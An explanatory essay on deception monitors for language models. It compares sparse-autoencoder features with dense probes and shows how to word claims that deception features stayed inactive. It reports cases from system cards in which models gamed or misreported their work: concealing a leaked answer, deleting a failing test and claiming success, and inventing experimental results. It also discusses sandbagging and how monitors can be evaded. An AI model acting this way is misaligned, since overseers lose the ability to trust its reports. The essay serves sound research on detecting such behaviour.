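In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an account of negative results that compares how well one feature, several features and a dense probe detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A prompt still counted as harmful if it contained a successful *jailbreak*, which is wording designed to get past the model's refusals.

The team trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless instructions from another. Their harder test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including some that look harmful but aren't. It also used jailbreaks absent from training and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating the text in capitals. All the monitors used layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model.

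| Monitor | Prompts like the training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Failed to fit even the training set | Below the dense probe, though close in some cases |
| 2 to 50 features | Nearly perfect with enough features | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |

In its summary, the team says about 20 features are enough, while in the detailed results five or more close most of the gap. Training the autoencoders further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. The result on new prompts surprised the researchers most, because they had expected the sparse probes to generalise better.

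They also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. Using the original Gemma Scope reconstructions lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on held-out prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompt. A developer who compares probes on activation vectors and reconstructions should therefore include unfamiliar kinds of deception, because the loss may otherwise be too small to detect.

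An AUROC of 0.999 sounds like perfect recall, but it guarantees less than that. If a threshold flags a share $a$ of the honest examples, every deceptive example it misses scores no higher than all of those flagged honest ones. An AUROC of $A$ leaves only a share $1-A$ of pairs in the wrong order, so recall $r$ satisfies

$$1 - r \;\le\; \frac{1-A}{a}$$

With an AUROC of $A = 0.999$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate could be as high as 10%. The DeepMind probe's real miss rate may be far lower, but AUROC alone doesn't show that the probe reaches the 99% recall that would cut the chance of deception a hundredfold.

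The DeepMind team offers several explanations for the features' poor performance. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or not at all. It may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. The team suspects a mixture of these. Better autoencoders would help with only some of them.

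Features did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. Early on, one of the best features for separating the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training the final probes, and they acknowledge that the dense probe's success was partly due to the autoencoder.

### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

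The evidence on harmful intent covers only one concept in one model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an address is in Manhattan, and looked for conditions in which features would outperform ordinary methods. Working mainly with Gemma 2 9B, they compared probes built from 16 or 128 features with five ordinary methods applied to the activation vectors, including logistic regression.

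Their main test simulates a practitioner choosing between methods. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that scores best on validation data and then measures its performance on test data. The researchers ran this twice, with and without sparse probes among the choices. When labelled data were plentiful and balanced, the practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than in the run without sparse probes.

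They then made the task harder in four ways.

- Few examples: as few as two for training.
- Imbalance: as few as 5% of the examples in one class.
- Wrong labels: up to half of the training labels flipped. Here they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.
- New kinds of input: eight datasets with changes such as translation into another language, again with a direct comparison.

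Sparse probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and on the new kinds of input they often did worse than logistic regression. Probes did better with more features and with dictionaries that had a higher L0, but dictionary size made little difference.

A single feature can detect a concept well in one language and fail in another. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase at all. A deception feature chosen from English transcripts should therefore be tested in every language the model will use.

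Kantamneni and colleagues use probing as a proxy for the general usefulness of features, and they note that even a perfect set of features might give only a mild advantage in probing. This limitation matters less for a monitor, because its job, like a probe's, is to detect a known concept.

#### The dispute over features as classifiers

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a classifier built on features slightly outperformed one built on activation vectors on a task about the misuse of biology. They took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, which lets a classifier use evidence from anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, so they also tried taking the maximum on 60 of their datasets.

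| Comparison | Datasets on which the sparse probe won |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% |
| Sparse probe with maximum over tokens, dense probe on last token | 19.6% |
| Both free to use either the last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

In the last row, the dense side could use a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Bricken and colleagues had given their dense baseline the maximum of each number in the activation vector across tokens, which makes little sense if those numbers have no separate meaning. The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which a promising result for features would disappear once the researchers found a strong baseline. The researchers could not get the Anthropic dataset, so it may belong to the minority on which features do outperform dense baselines.

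I would still use features to check labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature often conflicted with labels that looked wrong. A vote among three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On those mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. Labels for deception are at least as doubtful, so I would reread examples that a good feature and a probe classify differently.

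Features are easier to inspect than dense probes, but by less than the table of options suggests. A feature comes with a ready-made description, but that description can be misleading. One feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly was labelled as being about researchers' names. A person can also inspect a dense probe by running it over a large body of text and reading what scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens. It scored punctuation highest, which exposed an accidental pattern in the dataset that they had first noticed through a feature.

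### A 2026 reply

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, accept that current autoencoders do badly on new inputs, but object to the conclusion that linear probes are the answer. A model may store a concept as a direction without any linear probe being able to read it out reliably, because superposition lets the other concepts interfere. They compare how many dimensions each kind of readout needs when a model stores $d$ concepts with $s$ of them present at once:

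$$\text{nonlinear: about } s\log\frac{d}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{linear: about } \frac{s^2}{\log s}\log\frac{d}{s}$$

For a million concepts with 100 present, the formulas give roughly 920 dimensions for a nonlinear method and 20,000 for a linear one. A typical activation vector has about 4,000. This is a reason why a probe for one concept might fail, but it does not prove that the probe must fail, because the formulas leave out constant factors and apply to recovering all the concepts.

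Linear probes and sparse autoencoders can both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Suppose the training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. In the researchers' artificial data, a linear probe that was perfect on the familiar pairs could fail on the new one, and ordinary autoencoders failed too. When the researchers supplied the true directions and solved for the active concepts separately on each input, they recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Doing the same with the autoencoder's learned directions did not close the gap, so they attribute the failure to the dictionary rather than the encoder. Engels and colleagues likewise gained only a few percent when they improved the encoder and kept the dictionary.

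On real activations, a learned dictionary with a separate search for every input beat TopK autoencoders on all eight Gemma 2 benchmark datasets. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, it was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on the raw activations. This is modest evidence in the method's favor. Both learning methods also performed poorly on the artificial data when the number of concepts grew large, so the method is not yet a substitute for a dense probe in a large model. The result about combinations is more useful for now, because a probe's training data can omit some combinations. For example, a probe trained on lies about money and honest reports about code has had no examples of lies about code.

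### Known concepts and unknown ones

In a position paper that first appeared in June 2025, Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the negative results with the continuing enthusiasm for autoencoders. In the tasks where autoencoders failed, someone had specified the concept in advance, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making the model more sycophantic. They succeeded in tasks where the goal was to discover the concept, such as finding which properties of a news headline predict how many people click on it. A list of thousands of readable features helps greatly with such tasks, but a probe doesn't help because someone has to choose the concept before training it.

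They also suggest that features do worse than probes on known concepts because a reconstruction gives a classifier less information about a token than the original activation vector does. This argument shows only that features can't contain more information than the vector. Whether they contain enough to detect a given concept has to be tested, and the DeepMind team found a loss for harmful intent.

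This distinction between discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones counts against using features to claim that deception is inactive, because the developer has already named deception. An auditor who finds three unexpected kinds of misbehaviour by browsing features has done useful work even if the features missed a fourth, but a monitor that missed the fourth would support a false claim of inactivity.

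People who use features in audits can accept most of this, since they are often looking for something nobody has named. The evidence that features help audits is mixed. The DeepMind team still sees promise in using features to debug puzzling behaviour, but *Telling FIBS* cites a 2026 study in which tools for looking inside a model gave an automated auditor no measurable benefit. Peng and colleagues concede that there are a growing number of positive results on known concepts, especially where cost and efficiency matter.

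The developer can combine the two uses. Features can help find a kind of deception missing from the test set, perhaps by showing what is unusual about transcripts that users later complained about. The developer then collects labelled examples of that kind and trains the monitor on them.

### AlignSAE: training a feature to match a named concept

The developer could train a feature to represent deception instead of searching a finished dictionary for one. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for simple facts about people. It reserves one feature, called a *slot*, for each named concept and leaves 10,000 features free to represent everything else. Training has two stages.

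1. Train the whole autoencoder in the usual way, on reconstruction and sparsity.
2. Continue training with labels. Extra loss terms reward the correct slot for being the most active one, penalise correlation between the slots and the free features, and require the slots to contain enough information to predict the answer.

The test used GPT-2 and 1,000 invented people, with questions about six relations such as birth city, employer and university. To measure how widely a concept is spread, Yang and colleagues take $B_k$, feature $k$'s share of the total average activity on that concept's examples, and compute

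$$\text{effective number of features} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_k \log B_k\Big)$$

The effective number of features is $m$ if $m$ features have equal shares, and about 1.7 if one feature has 90% and ten others have 1% each. It was in the hundreds to thousands for an ordinary autoencoder and about 1 for AlignSAE.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. For AlignSAE, the paper's measure counts only the six slots, so the result can't exceed six. For an ordinary autoencoder, it also counts features that are active on every question regardless of the relation, so the figure doesn't show that a single concept needs a thousand features. An effective number of 1 doesn't imply good recall either, because a feature that is inactive on 30% of a concept's examples can still account for all of the average activity.

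A better guide is how often the correct slot was the most active one. At the best-performing middle layer, this happened 100% of the time for familiar question templates and 91% for new ones, such as those using "alma mater" in place of "university". Without the loss term that ties concepts to slots, the rate fell to chance. Raising the university slot on a question about a birth date also made the model name the person's university instead, and such swaps succeeded about 85% of the time.

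With supervision, the developer knows which feature is meant to stand for the concept, and training discourages splitting and absorption on the labelled examples. But each supervised feature computes $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$ with weights fitted to labels, so it is similar to a linear probe with a decoder direction attached. Like a probe, it can miss a kind of deception that is absent from its labels.

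The method also assumes a fixed list of distinct concepts, with exactly one present in each example. The slots compete, and the accuracy figure depends only on which slot wins. It doesn't test whether all the slots stay inactive on text that involves none of the relations, and nearly all the text a deception monitor processes would be of that kind. Yang and colleagues leave fuzzier, open-ended concepts for future work.

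### What a dense probe misses

The results so far favour dense probes, but a probe learns whatever separates its positive and negative examples. Moustafa and colleagues found that a probe's recall could be nearly 100% on one kind of lie and zero on another.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) studied a popular recipe for training deception probes. The model processes the start of a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two conditions apart, so it should pick up the intention rather than the content. The paper tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B.

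| Probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked each top scorer after seeing the scores. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contained the information, and the other probes lacked training on the right kind of deception. Among 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the choice of true statements.

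On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score to 0.697. On the Convincing Game, where the model is told to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984. Natarajan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it.

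Instructed lies are common in training sets because they are easy to produce, but a safety case is about unprompted lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so as the source of unprompted lies. On these lies, a probe trained on instructed lies reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses) of 89%, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unprompted lies. The probe trained on unprompted lies reached 98% on instructed ones.

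That is a small loss for telling lies from honesty, but telling the kinds of lie apart was much harder. A probe trained to sort instructed responses into fabrication, omission and honesty correctly identified only 16% of the unprompted fabrications and 39% of the unprompted omissions. Some of the rest may have been classified as the other kind of lie, which a monitor would still flag. This is one researcher's study of one model, with another language model judging the responses, but it suggests that the training data should include at least some unprompted lies.

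More varied training data helps probes. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and their performance on realistic agent tasks improved as the data grew. In a test where a model denied having a hidden goal, one probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the truthful denials. That probe was a small neural network that took input from several layers and many tokens, so the result doesn't show that a simple linear probe would do as well. The 94% figure also doesn't cover misleading omissions, which the dataset leaves out.

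To test how well a probe detects unfamiliar kinds of deception, the developer can withhold one kind at a time from the training data. For example, they can train the probe on fabrication, concealment and strategic lying, measure its recall on omission, and then repeat the test for each of the other kinds. If recall on omission is 95% when the training set includes omissions and 40% when it doesn't, the developer should expect a roughly similar drop on kinds of deception missing from their dataset. This estimate is rough because the next unfamiliar kind may differ more from the training data than any of these four.

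### A rule for choosing

I would start with the dense probe, because it did better in most of the direct comparisons and the developer has to train one anyway. I would replace it with one or a few features only if they match its recall for every kind of deception, including held-out kinds, at the same false-alarm rate. In that case the features are better because a person can more easily see what triggered them. Otherwise, the developer can use the gap found in the earlier checks to decide what to monitor.

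| Gap in the tracked feature | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| None: high recall for every kind, in all or nearly all dictionaries | The feature alone |
| A few other features cover the cases it misses | That set of features |
| Many narrow features have each absorbed a little | A dense probe |
| Recall varies widely with dictionary size or seed | A dense probe, which does not depend on a dictionary |
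| The reconstruction has lost part of the concept | A dense probe |
| The feature and the probe both miss one kind | Neither, for that kind |

If a set of features looks promising, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* gives a sensible way to choose the features. The method picks the feature that best matches the labelled positives, removes the positives it catches, and repeats the process on the rest. It favours precision at each step because later features can catch cases that earlier ones missed but can't remove their false alarms. In tests on image models, sets chosen this way matched human-labelled concepts consistently better than single features did.

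The method stops adding features when the set's F1 no longer improves, which is too early to support a claim that the concept is inactive. Suppose the set catches 95 of 100 deceptive examples with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.974. Another feature would cut the misses from five to two but add four false alarms. F1 would fall to 0.970, so the method would leave that feature out. The developer should instead keep adding features until the set reaches a fixed false-alarm limit.

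A developer can also run a probe and a set of features together and raise an alarm if either responds. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the combined rate is at most 1%. Running both is worthwhile if they miss different examples, which the developer can check on the labelled set. The stricter thresholds may lower each monitor's recall, so the pair needs a fresh test against the probe alone at a 1% false-alarm rate.

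In the last row of the table, neither monitor can find the signal, so changing the threshold or dictionary won't help and the developer needs new evidence. The developer can collect more examples of this kind of deception and retrain the probe, try other layers or a more flexible probe, or have people or another model read the transcripts. Until one of these works on held-out examples, if the monitor flags nothing, that is not evidence that such deception is absent.

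## Word the inactivity claim so that its gaps are visible

A developer who has run all these checks knows roughly which deceptions the monitor would miss. If the developer reports only that "the deception features stayed quiet", readers won't learn what those gaps are. The invented audit below illustrates how much the developer could tell them.

### An audit of 600 deceptive transcripts

The developer has one tracked feature and 600 deceptive transcripts that it did not use to choose that feature: 200 fabrications, 200 omissions and 200 concealments. The set excludes strategic lying because the developer could not collect enough examples with trusted labels.

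The tracked feature is active on 420 of the transcripts, or 70%. It detects 190 fabrications, 130 omissions and 100 concealments, so a developer who tested it only on fabrications would have reported a recall of 95%.

Of the 180 transcripts that the tracked feature misses, 90 activate other features that share the concept, such as one for dodging a direct question. Another 48 activate features that have absorbed part of the concept and have labels like "fake invoice". Together, all these features catch 558 transcripts, or 93%.

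The developer then runs a linear probe on the last 42 transcripts and splits each score into the part from the features and the part from the reconstruction error. In 12 transcripts, many features each add a little to the score, but none adds enough to justify its own alarm. In 18, the signal is only in the error. The probe misses the remaining 12 as well.

| | Fabrication | Omission | Concealment | All |
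|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked feature catches | 190 | 130 | 100 | 420 |
| Split features add | 4 | 40 | 46 | 90 |
| Absorbing features add | 3 | 15 | 30 | 48 |
| Probe finds, spread over many features | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Probe finds, only in the error | 1 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| Neither finds | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

The set of features catches 98.5% of fabrications, 92.5% of omissions and 88% of concealments. It also flags 3% of honest transcripts, compared with 0.5% for the tracked feature alone.

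The overall figure of 93% depends on the test set being split equally among the three kinds of deception, which the developer chose for convenience. If 10% of the deceptions in real use were fabrications, 20% were omissions and 70% were concealments, the set of features would catch about 90% of them, and the tracked feature alone would catch 57.5% instead of 70%. A reader who has the recall for each kind can redo this calculation for any mix. Because of sampling error, the true miss rate for concealments, measured at 24 in 200, could be as high as about 16%.

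### Why the features need their own data

As with a single feature, the developer has to find the split and absorbing features on other transcripts and use the 600 only for scoring. A set chosen using those 600 can easily reach perfect recall on them without detecting any deception.

Suppose one of the missed concealments happens to take place in a bakery. A feature for bread is active on that transcript and on none of the honest transcripts in the test, so adding the feature to the monitor "recovers" the transcript. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, the developer could probably find a similar feature for nearly every miss. Adding 180 of them would bring recall on the test set to 100%, but none would help the monitor detect a new concealment that takes place in a bank.

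A search that keeps whichever features catch the most misses will do some of this automatically. Even if the audit's feature set caught 97% of the transcripts the developer used to choose it, the developer should report the 93% it caught on new ones.

The same goes for the 42 transcripts that the feature set missed. Reading them is the obvious next step, and the developer may well find a feature that catches most of the missed concealments. Once the developer adds that feature, the 600 transcripts have become selection data, and the enlarged set's recall needs to be measured on transcripts that nobody has searched. It makes sense to reserve a second test set from the start.

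### Four claims the developer could make

If neither the tracked feature nor any of the others activates on a batch of real transcripts, the developer could describe this result in at least four ways, each needing more evidence than the last.

| Claim | What it needs | Does the audit support it? |
|---|---|---|
| This feature stayed below its threshold on these inputs. | A record of the feature's activity | Yes, and it would hold without the audit |
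| These features together would have caught 93% of deceptions of the kinds tested. | Held-out recall for each kind, with the false-alarm rate | Yes, for the tested mix and within sampling error |
| The model did not represent deception at this layer. | A detector that misses no form in which the layer could hold the concept | No |
| The model was not deceptive. | Evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its activations | No |

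The first claim is a plain measurement, but its wording can imply a stronger one. For example, "The deception feature stayed silent" implies that the feature represents deception. It is safer to give the feature's number and put its label in quotation marks. In the Secret Agenda study, feature 14971, labeled "deception and betrayal", stayed dormant through most of the lies.

The second claim is the strongest one the audit supports, and it holds only for deceptions that resemble the test transcripts. If the developer produced all 600 transcripts by telling a model to lie, the 93% covers only instructed lies, and the developer would need to measure unprompted lies separately.

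The audit counts against the third claim. In 18 transcripts, the layer contained a signal of deception while every feature in the set was inactive, and in 12 more the signal was present but spread too thinly. The concept can therefore be present at the layer even when these features are inactive.

If the developer adds the probe to the monitor and neither the features nor the probe responds, the developer can say that the two together caught 588 of the 600 test transcripts, or 98%, at a false-alarm rate no higher than the sum of their separate rates. This is a stronger version of the second claim, but it falls short of the third because both missed the other 12 transcripts. In those, the model may not have represented the deception at that layer, or may have represented it in a form that a linear probe can't read, and the audit can't tell which.

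The fourth claim does not follow from the third either. A model can mislead its user while the relevant representation is in another layer, or out of a learned habit that involves no representation of deceiving anyone. A model can also represent deception without deceiving anyone, as it must to summarise a fraud trial honestly. Inactive features could support the argument that the model was not deceptive, but the developer would still have to check the model's statements against its actions and the information it had, for instance by comparing its report on the software tests with the test logs.

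### What to name, and when the claim expires

An inactivity claim is about one particular setup, so it has to name each part of that setup. Changing any part can make the recall figures out of date.

| Name | Detail to give | The claim expires if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint | Anyone trains the model further |
| Layer | The layer and which tokens count | The monitor reads another layer or other tokens |
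| Dictionary | Width, L0, seed, training text, feature numbers | The developer retrains it or changes the set of features |
| Threshold | The value for each feature, the rule for combining tokens, the false-alarm rate | Any value or the rule changes |
| Test set | Size, source, labelling rules, languages | The model's use changes, or someone tunes the monitor on the test set |
| Recall by kind | A figure for each kind, and the kinds not tested | A new kind of deception turns up |
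| Share in the error | Transcripts where only the error has the signal (18 of 600 here) | Reconstruction gets worse on new inputs |

If the developer has saved the features' activity on the test transcripts, scoring a new threshold takes only a few minutes. A new checkpoint takes more work because the autoencoder may reconstruct the new model's activations less well, and some of the old labels may no longer apply. For example, a false statement labelled as a lie because the old model had the correct information could be a mistake if the new model lacks it.

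There is some evidence that features change during *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual features on the model's behaviour often changed over post-training. This does not directly show how reliably features respond to a concept, but it is a good reason to measure recall again.

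Training can also undermine a monitor more directly. If a developer rewards the model for keeping certain features inactive, the model may learn to deceive in ways that don't activate them. Anthropic states that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. An inactivity claim should include a similar statement. Repeatedly fixing problems found this way might also weaken the monitor, because it removes the problems that the features can detect and leaves the others.

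It also helps to state what the evidence doesn't cover. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, does this in its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5. The summary sets out two claims about whether the model speeds up AI research at Anthropic, describes METR's access (for capability testing, ten business days through Anthropic's API), and states that METR did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Citing the summary as evidence of honesty would therefore contradict it.

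For the invented audit, the finished claim might read as follows.

> In 9,600 of 10,000 transcripts from checkpoint C, the 14 features listed below stayed under their thresholds on every token the model wrote (layer 20, dictionary D). On 600 held-out deceptive transcripts, the same features flagged 98.5% of fabrications, 92.5% of omissions and 88% of concealments. They also flagged 3% of honest transcripts. A probe detected 30 of the 42 deceptive transcripts that the features missed, including 18 that it detected only in the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct. The tests did not cover strategic lying or any language except English. Training never used these features as a signal. Retraining the model or the dictionary would invalidate these figures.

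This wording is much less reassuring than "the deception features stayed quiet", and it lets a reader disagree with the developer about something specific, such as whether 88% is enough for a model that handles confidential records.

### How Anthropic's system cards treat silent features

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on investigations of the model's internals, including experiments on suppressing its representations of being tested. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists sparse-autoencoder features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

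The Mythos Preview card of April 2026 describes a large monitoring effort based on features. The team trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used contrasting pairs of texts to pick out features for concepts they had listed in advance, then added others they had noticed in individual transcripts.

They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's maximum activity in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if a feature's maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most concerning clusters.

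This worked well for finding things. In one episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. The feature that flagged the transcript was labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which few people would have put on a list of features for catching misuse of files.

The card omits several of the items above that an inactivity claim needs. It gives the approximate layer and the rule for the threshold, but not the features' recall, the number of features in the autoencoder, or the size of the reconstruction error. The analyses also used various early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the behaviour they illustrate may not fully represent the final model's.

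The percentile rule may also limit recall. If the calibration set has the same mix of transcripts as the training run, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts. If 3% of transcripts involve deception, a single feature could then catch at most about a third of the deceptive ones, even if it ranked every deceptive transcript above every honest one. A calibration set without deception would remove this limit.

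None of this is a fault in a search tool, and the card presents the flagged episodes as case studies. But in one place, Anthropic draws a conclusion from feature inactivity. An earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search query that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened its confidence interval to make the answer look less suspicious.

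Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, and the card presents this as a sign that the leak was "genuinely accidental".

That may well be right. The model was working on an unrelated bug, and the later activity shows that the autoencoder had relevant features that could respond in this transcript. However, we would expect features for having privileged information to respond after the model had seen the answer. Telling an accident from a deliberate search would require features that respond to the *intention* to look, and the card does not report how often any feature responds to that. It would be more exact to say that none of the features of concern was active when the model wrote the query, and that their recall for deliberate searches is unknown.

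Anthropic declines to draw this kind of conclusion in another case in the same card. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The team also used an *activation verbalizer*, a version of the model trained to describe activation vectors in words. On about 10% of the tokens, its descriptions mentioned a grader or the prospect of being graded, but the team found no active feature for awareness of a grader. They attributed this to the autoencoder, which may have been too small to learn such a feature.

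The team also used the verbalizer in the database episode, but the card includes its descriptions only from after the answer had appeared, not from when the model wrote the query. In the episode with the deleted test, the descriptions showed what the features had missed. Without them, a reader might have concluded that the model was not thinking about grading at all. Anthropic says that a verbalizer can make up details, but here its descriptions were consistent over many tokens.

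By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its method. The model internals section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders instead of sparse-autoencoder features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

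Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that is missing from its output. In one coding session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 wrote that the second of its two strategies had won decisively "in my runs", although the model had no way to run code. According to the descriptions of its activations at that point, it had never run the experiment and was making the result up.

A description that does not mention deception raises the same problem as an inactive feature. The training objective does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, and a description could be enough to reconstruct most of a vector while leaving out the part that matters. A developer could measure the recall of these descriptions on the same 600 transcripts by counting how often they mention the deception. The September analysis can't provide that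 figure because it used transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

The same card has a better-worded negative result in its passage on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The passage gives the sample sizes, the model versions and the scale. Anthropic examined 500 random transcripts from biological and chemical tests of a version without the usual training to refuse, and 300 from cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5.1. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

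The claim leaves out the grader's recall. If the grader detected every case, finding none in 500 would put the true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. If it detected only half, the upper limit would be about 1.2%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", based on the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) emphasises a behavioural audit over thousands of simulated scenarios and adds that the testing still has limits. The *Risk Report* argues through numbered claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". It lists limitations separately, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. An inactivity claim could serve as evidence in this kind of argument,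 as long as its recall figures and the kinds of deception it was not tested on appear alongside it.
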